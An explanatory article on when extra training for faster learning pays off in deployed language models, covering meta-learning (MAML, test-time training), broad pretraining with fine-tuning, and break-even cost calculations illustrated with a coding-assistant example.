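# When extra training for faster learning pays off in deployed AI systems

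## Background: paying during training to learn faster later

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, does most of its learning before it is deployed. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts that text well. Customers then bring tasks that the training data never covered, and teaching the model those tasks costs more money. A developer can reduce that later cost by spending more during training, so that the finished model learns a new task from fewer examples or with less computing. The developer pays for the extra training once, and the savings build up gradually. Calculating when the savings exceed the extra spending takes only simple arithmetic, but the inputs depend on matters researchers still dispute, such as how readily a trained model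 learns and how much of the new material it keeps.

Suppose a software company buys a coding assistant. The company has its own conventions for how to name functions, where to put tests, and which internal library to use for dates. Its code is private, so these conventions weren't in any model's training data. The assistant may write excellent Python that a reviewer still sends back because it doesn't follow them.

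### From pretraining to daily use

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, which produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task or domain. It needs far less computing but a good deal of human labour.

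The developer then releases the model, either by publishing the weights for download or by selling access to a copy on its own machines. Engineers call each run of the finished model inference. Most products keep changing after release, as developers continue to fine-tune the models and connect them to databases of recent facts, which spares them a second pretraining run.

Developers measure pretraining text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual guideline comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that roughly 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a fixed training budget (*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, 2026). Developers routinely use far more, which is called overtraining. The smallest of the original Llama 3 models, for example, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao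 and Ren, 2026) calculates this as about 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than ninety times the guideline. Developers overtrain on purpose because a small model with very long training can match a bigger one and costs less each time somebody runs it.

How a developer pretrains a model may also affect how well it learns afterwards. Plasticity is a trained model's ability to learn from new data under a fixed training budget, and the scores developers usually look at don't measure it. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that models gained more from fine-tuning when they were pretrained with stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. A base model that scored worse than another after pretraining could outperform it after fine-tuning. A company that chooses the base model for its coding assistant by published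 scores could therefore choose the wrong one.

### Where a released model can change

Adaptation, broadly defined, is any change that makes a trained model better at a new task. The change can be made in the model's context, in stored files or in its weights, and where it is made greatly affects the cost.

The context is the text that the model receives as input. When a programmer pastes the company's style guide into a conversation and the assistant follows it, the assistant is learning in context, without any change to its weights. In-context learning lasts only as long as the guide stays in the input, so in a new conversation the programmer has to paste it again and the model has to process it again.

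Stored files save users from pasting in the same material every session. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context and loads two kinds of file: instructions that people write, such as coding standards and naming conventions, and notes that the model writes after a user corrects it. The files persist between sessions, but the model still has to learn from them in context each time. Anthropic advises keeping an instruction file under 200 lines, because longer files use more context and the model follows them less reliably. A firm with forty pages of conventions therefore has to decide which ones to load and when.

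The company can also change the assistant's weights by fine-tuning it on the company's repository. This costs more, but the assistant should then follow the conventions without reading anything first. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the weights of its Composer model from live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting billions of tokens of user interactions, turning users' reactions into a reward signal, and shipping a new version as often as every five hours once it has passed a set of tests. Every user gets the same version. In March 2026 the team was still exploring versions for particular organisations, which the company in the example would want.

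Test-time training works on an even shorter cycle, with the model updating some of its weights during use, on the input it has just received. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that reads a long text in chunks of about a thousand tokens and takes a training step after each chunk. This compresses the text's content into the weights, so the model can produce each new word without searching a growing store of everything it has read. Only the last quarter of the network's blocks changes, and those blocks also contain a frozen component to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

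That precaution guards against forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training. For example, an assistant trained heavily on one company's Python may get worse at JavaScript. The goal of continual learning is to make lasting updates during deployment that add useful abilities without erasing old ones. People use the term both for keeping a folder of notes and for changing the model's weights daily. These methods differ greatly in price and risk, so a claim about continual learning is hard to interpret without knowing which part of the system changes.

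### Training for the learning itself

So far, the model has learned the company's conventions with whatever learning ability it happened to have. A developer can also train a model to learn more easily, which is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes this as two nested loops. The inner loop learns one task. The outer loop runs over many tasks and changes the starting point or the learning rule so that the inner loop works better, for instance faster. For the coding assistant, one run of the inner loop would learn a single project's conventions from a few of its files. The outer loop would repeat this over thousands of public projects and adjust the starting weights until a few files are enough.

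Ordinary pretraining has no such target. It minimises the prediction error at W₀, the weights at release, averaged over all tokens. Tandon and colleagues point out that a model that updates itself as it reads predicts token t with Wₜ₋₁, the weights after training on the first t − 1 tokens of a new text, so the error at Wₜ₋₁ is the one that matters in use. Their outer loop minimises that error directly. The model is both trained and tested on each training text, and the outer loop has to compute how a change in the starting weights would alter the result of that training.

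The boundary between meta-learning and ordinary training is blurry. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) treats in-context learning as an inner loop that emerges when the outer loop is ordinary training on varied documents with recurring structure. On this view, the training of every large language model already includes some meta-learning, and the developer is deciding how much more to add.

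Comparing ways to use extra training requires a measure of how fast the resulting models learn. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes adaptation efficiency, which is the model's error on a new kind of case before adaptation minus its error after k examples. Plotting this against k shows how much the model gains from three examples and how much from thirty. Because it measures only improvement, a model that starts out badly can score well, so anyone choosing between models would also want to see the final error.

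### The break-even point

Suppose a developer has two routes to equally good results. Route A costs F_A once and then a for each new task. Route B costs F_B once and then b for each new task. After n tasks the totals are F_A + an and F_B + bn. If route A costs more at the start and less per task, it becomes the cheaper one when

n > (F_A − F_B) / (b − a).

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the number of tasks at which the later savings equal the extra training cost. Zhao and Ren derive the same expression for everyday use, with served tokens in place of tasks, so the break-even point is the extra training cost divided by the saving per token.

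Suppose a developer of coding assistants counts each new client company as one task. It spends an extra 2 million dollars on training, which cuts the cost of adapting the assistant to each company from 500 dollars to 100. The developer saves 400 dollars per task, so it recovers its investment after 5,000 tasks. It signs up 600 companies a month and replaces the model after six months. By then it has served 3,600 companies and saved 1.44 million dollars, which leaves it 560,000 dollars short of recovering its investment. If it kept the model for a full year instead, it would serve 7,200 companies and finish 880,000 dollars ahead.

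### What the formula leaves out

Equal quality is a strong assumption. *Librarian Agents* (2026) is about language models that organise a collection of documents in advance to make later questions about it easier to answer. The version with extra training used more tokens per question than the version without, but it was also right more often, and at ten questions per collection it used 33.8% fewer tokens per expected correct answer. Dividing tokens by accuracy is a crude correction, though, because it leaves out the harm a wrong answer can do. A wrong convention in a company's code, for example, may take somebody an afternoon to undo.

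Demand is uncertain too, and Zhao and Ren point out that the expected saving and the chance of saving anything are separate quantities. Again with invented numbers, suppose the developer above has a one in ten chance of serving 60,000 companies and otherwise serves 1,000. Average demand is 6,900 companies, well above the break-even point, and the expected gain is 760,000 dollars. But nine times out of ten, the developer loses 1.6 million dollars. A firm that makes many such investments can rely on the average, but a small firm may not be able to.

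Serving cost, the price of running the model once it has adapted, also matters. An assistant with the conventions in its weights can work from a short prompt, while one that relies on files has to read them in every session, so the difference in cost depends on the price of tokens. In *TRACER* (2026), a method for training how much of each tool's output an agent keeps in its context, training cost $2,800 and saved about 39,000 tokens a session. At 1,000 sessions a day, the savings cover the training cost in about 24 days if tokens cost $3 per million, or 42 days if they cost $1.70. This calculation omits the calls to the model that writes the summaries, as well as integration and maintenance, so the actual payback period is probably longer.

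A short service life was the problem in the invented example, and a developer that releases a better model every few months shortens the life of its own investments. Published break-even figures can also depend on an assumed service life. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model on local hardware with a paid outside service for extracting facts from radiology reports. Setting up the local model cost about 6 dollars, and the break-even point was roughly 900 reports a year. That figure spreads the cost over three years, so a hospital that changed models after one year would need about 2,700 reports. The 6 dollars also covers only the labelling and the final training run. Including all 20 experimental runs, 67 dollars in total, raises the threshold to about 10,000 reports a year. The larger figure seems fairer for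 a team starting from nothing, while a second hospital that copies the finished recipe can use the smaller one.

The cost of checking each changed model also belongs in a or b. If route A changes weights while route B only edits a file, and checking the new weights costs an extra 400 dollars per company, the invented example has no saving left.

### Amortisation

All these calculations involve amortisation, which here means doing work once in training instead of repeating it for each task. The word generally means spreading out a cost, and *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces its use in this field to researchers in statistical inference who had to solve many similar problems. In one of the tutorial's examples, solving a batch of 1,024 similar problems from scratch takes 8 seconds, while a network trained on problems of that kind predicts solutions of the same quality in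 0.4 milliseconds.

This works only when the problems resemble one another. Amos notes that networks which predict the whole solution in one step do best when the solutions are predictable and the range of cases isn't too large. Hospedales and colleagues describe a corresponding failure in meta-learning, called meta-overfitting, in which what the outer loop learned from its practice tasks doesn't carry over to new ones. It is relatively common, especially when there are few practice tasks. Naming rules and folder layouts probably vary within a range that public code covers well. A company with its own programming language may get little from the extra training, in which case the 400-dollar saving would be much smaller or absent.

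Overtraining adds to the cost of training a model in order to lower the cost of each later request. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of inference to the Chinchilla calculation and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. The same reasoning extends to learning speed. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters that pause after each stretch of text and process it again, N times in all, to improve their stored representation of it. Training takes about N times the usual compute. On unfamiliar code, the model with N = 2 predicted as well as an ordinary model while using 2.10 times fewer tokens of context. With N = 4 the figure was 2.39, so the second doubling of training compute helped much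 less than the first. The ordinary model did better at the very beginning of a text, when there was little context to learn from, so a buyer with short tasks would benefit little from the extra training.

### Four views on where to spend

Some researchers, including Tandon and colleagues, would train for adaptability directly, because a model that will learn in use should be optimised for how it performs after learning. Others would invest in broad pretraining and fine-tune afterwards, expecting a model with wide enough knowledge to need little special preparation to learn the rest. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sets out a less expensive approach, in which models adapt mostly through context and stored files. Models keep getting better at using notes and long inputs, and on this view they should become quite useful learners that way over 2026 and 2027. Still others think deployed weights will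 have to keep learning. People such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give this position its urgency. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects that it is easier to solve than it seems.

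## The case for training a model to learn quickly

Training for adaptability means minimising a model's error after further learning, instead of its error at release. The mathematical case for this is hard to dispute, because the starting weights that perform best at release aren't necessarily the ones that perform best after learning. Researchers disagree about how large the difference is in real models, and whether it justifies a more expensive training run.

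### MAML

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training software measures the loss, a number that rises as the predictions get worse, and calculates how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. The list of those rates is the gradient, written ∇L. The software then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known way to prepare a network for this process. Their method, MAML, works with any model that learns by gradient descent. The inner loop takes a task i, draws a few examples from it, and makes one step (or several) from the shared starting weights W:

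W′ᵢ = W − α∇Lᵢ(W)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i and α is the step size. The outer loop tests the adapted weights W′ᵢ on fresh examples from the same task, and searches for the starting weights that make the total of these test losses as small as possible:

minimise over W: Σᵢ Lᵢ(W′ᵢ) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(W − α∇Lᵢ(W))

It does so by gradient descent too, with a step size β of its own:

W ← W − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(W′ᵢ)

Ordinary pretraining on the same tasks would minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(W). The two objectives differ only in whether they measure the loss before or after the inner step.

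Finn and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with MAML on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, which a small network had to learn from as few as five points. Pretraining on all the waves together gave the network contradictory targets, because the same input has a different answer in each wave, and fine-tuning on five points wasn't enough for it to learn a new wave. A network that started from MAML's weights recovered the wave from five points, and could fill in half of the range when all the points lay in the other half.

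Coding conventions contradict one another in much the same way. One company wants underscores in its function names and another wants capitals, and an average of the two would help neither. But this is less of a problem for a language model than it was for the small network, because a language model can often infer the convention from the surrounding code.

### One step, worked through

A model with a single weight w shows why the two objectives lead to different starting points. Suppose it has two tasks. The first has loss ½w², so its best weight is 0. The second has loss 2(w − 10)², so its best weight is 10, and its loss curves four times as sharply. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses and settles at w = 8, close to the second task's optimum because the same distance from the optimum adds more loss on that task.

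Now let the model take one inner step with α = 0.2. The first task's gradient is w, so the step multiplies the distance from that task's optimum by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The second task's gradient is 4(w − 10), so there the step multiplies the distance by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The model learns the second task almost completely in one step, whichever weight it starts from, so the starting point should favour the first. Putting the adapted weights into the two losses gives the outer objective

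½(0.8w)² + 2(0.2(w − 10))² = 0.32w² + 0.08(w − 10)²

which is smallest at w = 2.

| Starting weight | Total loss before the step | First task after | Second task after | Total loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary training) | 40 | 20.48 | 0.32 | 20.8 |
| 2 (MAML) | 130 | 1.28 | 5.12 | 6.4 |
| 5 (first-order MAML) | 62.5 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

At release, the MAML start has more than three times the loss of the other start, but it ends with less than a third. The numbers were chosen to illustrate this effect. If both losses curved equally sharply, the two objectives would give the same starting weight, and the outer loop would have no benefit. In this simple setting, the benefit comes entirely from differences in how fast the model learns each task.

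### Gradients of gradients

To find w = 2 by gradient descent, the outer loop has to know how the loss after the step depends on the weight before it. By the chain rule,

slope of the outer loss = (slope at the adapted weight) × (1 − α × curvature)

The second factor measures how far the adapted weight moves when the starting weight moves. It contains the curvature, a second derivative, because the inner step already contains a first derivative. For a model with n weights, the curvature is an n × n table, so a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. Software computes only the product it needs, using an extra backward pass through the network, and never writes out the full table.

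That pass takes time, and the software must also keep the inner step's intermediate results in memory until the outer step is finished. If there are several inner steps, it has to work back through all of them. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes training a language model this way. A batch of just 16 examples nearly filled the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

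First-order MAML avoids the extra pass by treating the second factor as 1. In the example above, it stops at w = 5, which is better than ordinary training but worse than full MAML. On real images, the shortcut barely reduced accuracy. In Finn and colleagues' test of distinguishing five new classes from one example of each, full MAML scored 48.7% and the first-order version 48.1%. With five examples of each class, both scored about 63.1%. Dropping the second derivatives made the computation roughly 33% faster. The team attributes the similar accuracy partly to networks of this type being nearly linear over short distances, which makes the curvature close to zero.

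### Treating each text as a task

MAML needs a separate dataset for each of many practice tasks, but language-modelling data isn't divided that way. Tandon and colleagues therefore treated each text as a separate task. Their method, End-to-End Test-Time Training (TTT-E2E), is the strongest current demonstration that optimising for the loss a model reaches after learning can work at a useful scale.

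The model reads a text in chunks of b tokens. It predicts every token in chunk i with the weights it had after the previous chunk, Wᵢ₋₁. It then averages the gradients of those predictions and takes one step:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁), summing over the tokens t in chunk i

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t and η is the step size. The outer loop averages the losses that the model actually incurred along the way, over all T tokens of the text, and adjusts the starting weights W₀ to reduce them:

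L(W₀) = (1/T) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Ordinary training minimises what Tandon and colleagues call the naive loss, in which W₀ makes every prediction:

L_naive(W₀) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(W₀)

Even a conventionally trained model predicts text better when a developer lets it update itself as it reads. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) cites earlier work in which such updates cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.3 to 16.4 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

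To test what the outer loop adds, Tandon and colleagues built a toy model without attention, the mechanism that lets a language model look back at earlier tokens, so its weight updates were its only memory. When the model started from weights produced by naive training, the updates improved its predictions only slightly. When it started from weights produced by the outer loop, it predicted almost as well as a model with full attention. This is the cleanest evidence for the direct approach, because both versions updated their weights during use and differed in what training had optimised. However, the experiment was very small, using texts of 128 tokens.

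In the full-size model, chunks longer than about 1,000 tokens noticeably worsened predictions, while shorter ones made training unstable and left the chips underused. Because the weights stay the same within a chunk, the model needs another way to use information from earlier in the chunk. It keeps attention over a sliding window of about the last 8,000 tokens, which more than covers the current chunk.

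In the inner loop, the researchers updated the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and froze the attention layers, because updating those destabilised the outer loop. *GradLev* (2026), which describes a related design, calls weights that change during use "fast weights" and weights that only the outer loop trains "slow weights".

The fast weights have to store everything that has passed out of the attention window, so their number matters. In a 24-layer model with 760 million parameters, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep pace with full attention as texts got longer. Updating six was enough, and twelve did about as well, so the team chose to update a quarter of the layers. Each updated block also has a second MLP layer, which stays frozen to protect earlier knowledge. To keep the comparison fair, the team narrowed the MLP layers throughout the network so that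 the total number of parameters stayed the same.

### What the method gained

Tandon and colleagues compared TTT-E2E with a standard transformer language model that used full attention over the entire text. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. TTT-E2E predicted slightly better than the transformer at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and its advantage didn't shrink as the texts grew. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two other designs with a fixed-size memory, fell behind on long texts. Full attention needs more computation per token as the text gets longer and TTT-E2E doesn't, so TTT-E2E read a 128,000-token input 2.7 times faster. However, it was much worse than the transformer at finding an exact string in a long text.

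The gain doesn't come from the changed architecture. Trained without any updates, the 760-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.825, practically the same as the ordinary transformer's 2.827. With updates, its loss was 2.805. But much of the advantage appears early in a text, some of it before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because their model's starting weights need to suit only the first chunk, since later updates will adapt them to the rest, while an ordinary model's weights have to suit everything that might come later.

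Lee and colleagues interpret the same curves less favourably. Over the first 8,000 tokens, TTT-E2E's lead stays about constant, while the lead of their own models, which pause to reprocess each stretch of text, grows with the context. They also calculate that TTT-E2E stores about 1.29 gigabytes of fast weights for each text on top of a 2.5-gigabyte cache, so it uses roughly 52% more memory than the ordinary model at that length.

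The memory objection holds only for short texts. An ordinary model's cache grows with the text, so by Lee and colleagues' figures it needs more memory than TTT-E2E beyond about 12,000 tokens. The constant lead is a stronger objection, because adaptation efficiency counts only improvement, and two models whose errors differ by a constant amount are therefore equally efficient learners. On this evidence, TTT-E2E learns from a long text about as well as full attention does, with much less computation per token. That is commercially valuable, but it doesn't show that the outer loop made the model learn faster than an ordinary transformer.

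### Slower training against faster reading

TTT-E2E's big weakness is its training time. On an H200 chip, it took 3.4 times as long as the ordinary transformer to train on texts of 8,000 tokens. It was 1.2 times faster at 128,000 tokens, but developers do most of their pretraining on short texts. In Tandon and colleagues' recipe, the later stage of training on long texts uses only 5% as many tokens as pretraining.

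If an ordinary pretraining run costs $1 million and cost is proportional to time, the TTT-E2E run costs $3.4 million, or $2.4 million more, ignoring the smaller long-text stage. The TTT-E2E model reads a 128,000-token input 2.7 times as fast, which saves 63% of the cost of reading it with the ordinary model. By this rough estimate, the developer breaks even once reading inputs of that length with the ordinary model would have cost about $3.8 million. A product that reads whole repositories all day might reach that point, but one that mostly receives short questions probably won't, because the speed advantage shrinks as inputs get shorter.

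Tandon and colleagues see two ways to reduce the training time. One is to write a version of the fast attention software most developers use that supports gradients of gradients, which the current software doesn't. The other is to pretrain an ordinary transformer and switch on the outer loop only towards the end. If the outer loop covered the last tenth of pretraining, the extra cost in the example would fall to 240,000 dollars and the break-even point to about 380,000 dollars of reading. The team left both ideas for future work. The second matters more to a buyer because it would let meta-learning supplement ordinary pretraining rather than replace it.

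TTT-E2E's lead over full attention may also not hold at larger scales. The lead shrank as models grew to about 760 million parameters, then declined only slightly beyond that. Tandon and colleagues expect this slight decline to disappear in larger models, but that is an extrapolation, since their largest model is far smaller than a leading commercial system.

### Does ordinary pretraining do as well?

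The main objection to training a model to learn quickly is that a network with good general features hardly needs it, because ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on a few examples gives the same result with less training. In Finn and colleagues' five-class image test with one example per class, MAML scored 48.7% and a fine-tuning baseline 28.9%, but three years later *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) showed that the baseline had been too weak. Tian, Wang and colleagues pretrained a network on all the training classes together, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to the few new examples. This outperformed the best few-shot methods of the time.

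Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, objected that such comparisons mixed different architectures and meta-learning methods, so nobody could tell where the improvement came from. They compared pretraining with MAML on 21 few-shot benchmarks, using the same architecture and optimiser for both and training every model until it stopped improving. The pretrained models then adapted only their final layer, while the MAML models took five or ten gradient steps.

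Cohen's d measures the gap as the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results, and a value of 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Pretraining was ahead of MAML by 0.09 on benchmarks with similar tasks, while MAML was ahead by 0.105 on more diverse benchmarks. Both differences are tiny, and a single test with the language model GPT-2 showed no significant difference.

But the averages hide big differences between datasets. Pretraining won by more than one standard deviation on flowers and textures, and MAML won by about as much on aircraft and birds. A developer that serves one known field should therefore test both methods there. Training every model to convergence also favors MAML in the comparison, because it ignores the resources needed to reach convergence. Miranda and colleagues note that MAML needs more memory and is harder to train at large sizes.

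Work on agents that learn by trial and error gives the objection more support. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2022) points out that most of meta-learning's successes with such agents involved variations on a single task. When the new tasks were substantially different, pretraining on many tasks followed by fine-tuning did as well or better, and used less compute. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) similarly found that multi-task pretraining beat meta-learning for simulated walking and hopping robots that learned from 1 to 50 demonstrations, even though both methods had the same type of data.

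Meta-learning looks better where tasks are closely related and data is scarce. In *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026), MAML explained 39.7% of the variance in responses to neural stimulation after 1,000 calibration samples, compared with 34.5% for a simpler form of pretraining. This result fits Zhao's account of when meta-learning works, but it fits less well with Miranda and colleagues' finding that MAML was slightly better on the more diverse benchmarks. However, all of those benchmarks were limited to image classification.

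Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, studied what meta-learning does inside a network. Their simplest tasks were number patterns such as "5 42 5 42". Transformers with random starting weights scored an average of 0.06 out of 1 after five training steps on a new pattern, while those that started from weights trained with MAML, a meta-learning method, scored 1.00 after one step.

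Random weights are a weak baseline, though, and ordinary pretraining also produced networks that learned these patterns quickly. The two methods differed more clearly in how the weights changed during learning. After MAML, adding the weights adapted to the pattern (1, 5) to those for (2, 6) and subtracting those for (2, 5) gave a network that produced (1, 6) without any training on it. This worked much less reliably after ordinary pretraining. The difference suggests that the outer loop organises later learning as well as speeding it up, but a practical benefit on real tasks has yet to be shown.

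Later work makes the comparison in conditions closer to how developers train language models. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) alternates first-order MAML with ordinary next-token prediction in models of 11 million to 570 million parameters. Every model reached a given loss sooner than its conventionally trained counterpart, and the two larger ones gained two to three points on a test of recognising names in text. These results are encouraging for adding an outer loop to ordinary training, but a developer would want the comparison in chip hours, since a meta-learning step takes longer than an ordinary one.

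Most of the newer methods have not been compared with ordinary models at equal training cost. Tandon and colleagues matched parameters and tokens, but the ordinary transformer took less time to train and could have used the time saved to train on more text. Lee and colleagues' results give some idea of the benefit of more text. Their ordinary model with 1.2 billion parameters averaged 59.0% on six short tests after 33 billion tokens, and 62.3% after 99 billion with a slightly modified recipe. Their adaptive method used four times the computing per token and averaged 58.6% after 33 billion tokens. The tests were too short for the adaptive method to do anything, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect on long inputs. For a product with short inputs, the results favour spending the extra money on more text.

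### Cheaper ways to prepare a model

Much recent research tries to keep the benefit of an outer loop while using less compute. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) reviews the older shortcuts. Reptile, for example, trains on one task in the ordinary way and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained weights, which avoids computing second derivatives. Other methods update only a small part of the network in the inner loop, and one drops the inner loop and adjusts the network from a written description of the task.

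*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) takes the idea of updating only a small part of the model and applies it to reasoning problems. The model takes a few gradient steps on earlier attempts at a problem, changing only a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter, and then writes a final solution. The outer loop trains the model so that this final solution is good.

Two other designs aim to reduce the time the updates take. According to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), sending the full prediction gradient through every updated layer takes a lot of computation and prevents the software from processing chunks in parallel. Earlier designs avoided this by giving each updated layer its own local target. The new design also avoids the full gradient but uses next-token prediction as the signal. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*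 (2026) gives a formula that computes all the updates in a chunk at once, provided every gradient uses the weights from the start of the chunk. With this formula, models of up to 1.3 billion parameters trained as fast as the efficient chunk-based methods and predicted text about as well as earlier test-time training designs.

In Lee and colleagues' method, the network learns how to revise its stored representation of a text instead of following a prescribed inner step. They regard this as a more flexible kind of meta-learning than gradient descent on a fixed loss. The method requires extra training, and making N passes over each stretch of text lengthens the wait for the first word of an answer about N-fold. The slowdown after that is small. With 128,000 tokens of context, generating text took 2.6% longer for N = 2 and 7.6% longer for N = 4. The method therefore suits a product that generates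 a lot of output for each text it processes.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAAST*, take a more radical approach and adapt a model without any gradients. They freeze an ordinary pretrained model and use it to convert each labelled example into two lists of numbers, a key for the input and a value for the correct output. They stack the keys into a matrix K and the values into a matrix V, and look for the matrix W that makes KW as close as possible to V. This is linear regression, so there is an exact solution:

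W* = K†V

K† is the pseudoinverse of K, which is used in place of the inverse when a matrix has none. The software computes W* in a single pass, uses it as fast weights, and can then discard the examples. To avoid fitting noise, it ignores directions in which the keys hardly vary.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FAAST scored 73.8% with five examples per class, against 71.9% for a linear layer trained by gradient descent. With all the data, it scored 86.7% against 88.3%, but used about 95% less chip time. The results on text are more mixed. FAAST adapted the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to Wikipedia articles in 0.2 chip hours, lowering its perplexity from 17.41 to 15.35. Gradient descent reached 13.60 in 3 hours, so FAAST achieved a little over half the improvement of gradient descent in a fifteenth of the time.

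For language models, FAAST trains one layer in advance, which feeds the output of the fast weights back into the network. Bao and colleagues train this layer once on varied text and then keep it fixed for every task. Perplexity fell to 13.23 when that text included the Wikipedia training articles, but including them makes this a less demanding test of learning something new.

The FAAST paper also acknowledges that the method depends on the quality of the frozen features and may do poorly on problems that need several steps of reasoning or long-range planning. A linear map could capture the association between a type of file and the folder where a company keeps it, but probably not the understanding of an unfamiliar internal framework needed to design software with it.

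Even with these limits, FAAST complicates the case for an outer loop, because it makes an ordinary pretrained model cheaper to adapt. In the earlier break-even example, extra training cut the cost per company from 500 dollars to 100. If a method like FAAST brought the ordinary model's cost down to 200 dollars, extra training would save only 100 dollars per company, and the developer would need 20,000 companies instead of 5,000 to recover its 2 million dollars.

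## The case for broad pretraining followed by fine-tuning

FAAST can adapt a model with so little compute because the pretrained network underneath has already learned most of what a new task needs. Supporters of broad pretraining generalise from cases like this and regard pretraining as the best way to prepare a model for later learning, because the developer does it once and it helps with every task that follows. An outer loop prepares a model for tasks that resemble its practice tasks, but a developer can't be sure which tasks its clients will bring. Some users of a coding assistant will also want help with contracts or spreadsheets, and broad pretraining gives the model a better start on those too.

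*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) shows how much compute repeated training can use. In its experiments on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, two models received extra training on each puzzle separately. That training took about 76% of the roughly 4,900 chip-hours used. A developer with many tasks therefore has good reason to spend compute on pretraining, provided that it shortens the later learning.

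### What pretraining is worth in fine-tuning data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to express the benefit in units of data. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When fine-tuning data is scarce, it follows a simple formula:

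D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the size of the fine-tuning dataset in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the team fitted values of k = 1.9 × 10⁴, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about as much as a small codebase contains. D_F^0.18 is then 9.68 and N^0.38 is 774, so

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

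That is about 475 times the data the model was fine-tuned on. The measured curve for this model shows a larger benefit, about 1,000 times. The formula is a single fit to models whose sizes span four orders of magnitude, so it can easily be off by a factor of two for any one of them.

Dividing D_T by D_F gives the multiplier for any dataset, kN^β / D_F^(1−α). The multiplier shrinks as the dataset grows, falling from 475 with 300,000 characters of Python to about 72 with 3 million. Pretraining therefore helps a company most when it has little data of its own.

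The exponents also show how using a larger model compares with adding fine-tuning data. A model ten times as large transfers 10^0.38 ≈ 2.4 times as much effective data. The exponent for fine-tuning data is much smaller, so a similar increase takes about a hundred times as much data (100^0.18 ≈ 2.3). A software company can't write a hundred times as much code to teach an assistant its conventions, but it can choose a larger model. The larger model costs more for every token it processes, which this comparison leaves out.

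The comparison also leaves out the compute used for pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues consider this reasonable for somebody who starts from an existing model, but the developer of that model has to count it. They pretrained on 24 billion characters of text, which replaced 142 million characters of Python in the example above, or about 170 characters of text for each character of Python. If that much Python were available, training on it directly would take far less compute. Assuming every character takes the same compute, the developer would need about 170 tasks that benefited as much as Python did to make up for the compute used in pretraining. The case for pretraining therefore depends on task data being scarce and on many tasks sharing the same model.

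### Ossification

In some of the experiments, pretraining hurt performance. Models with 1 million parameters learned Python better from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of it. Some small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model trained from scratch needs to get within about 1% of its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and compared pretraining to a bad starting point that the weights have trouble leaving.

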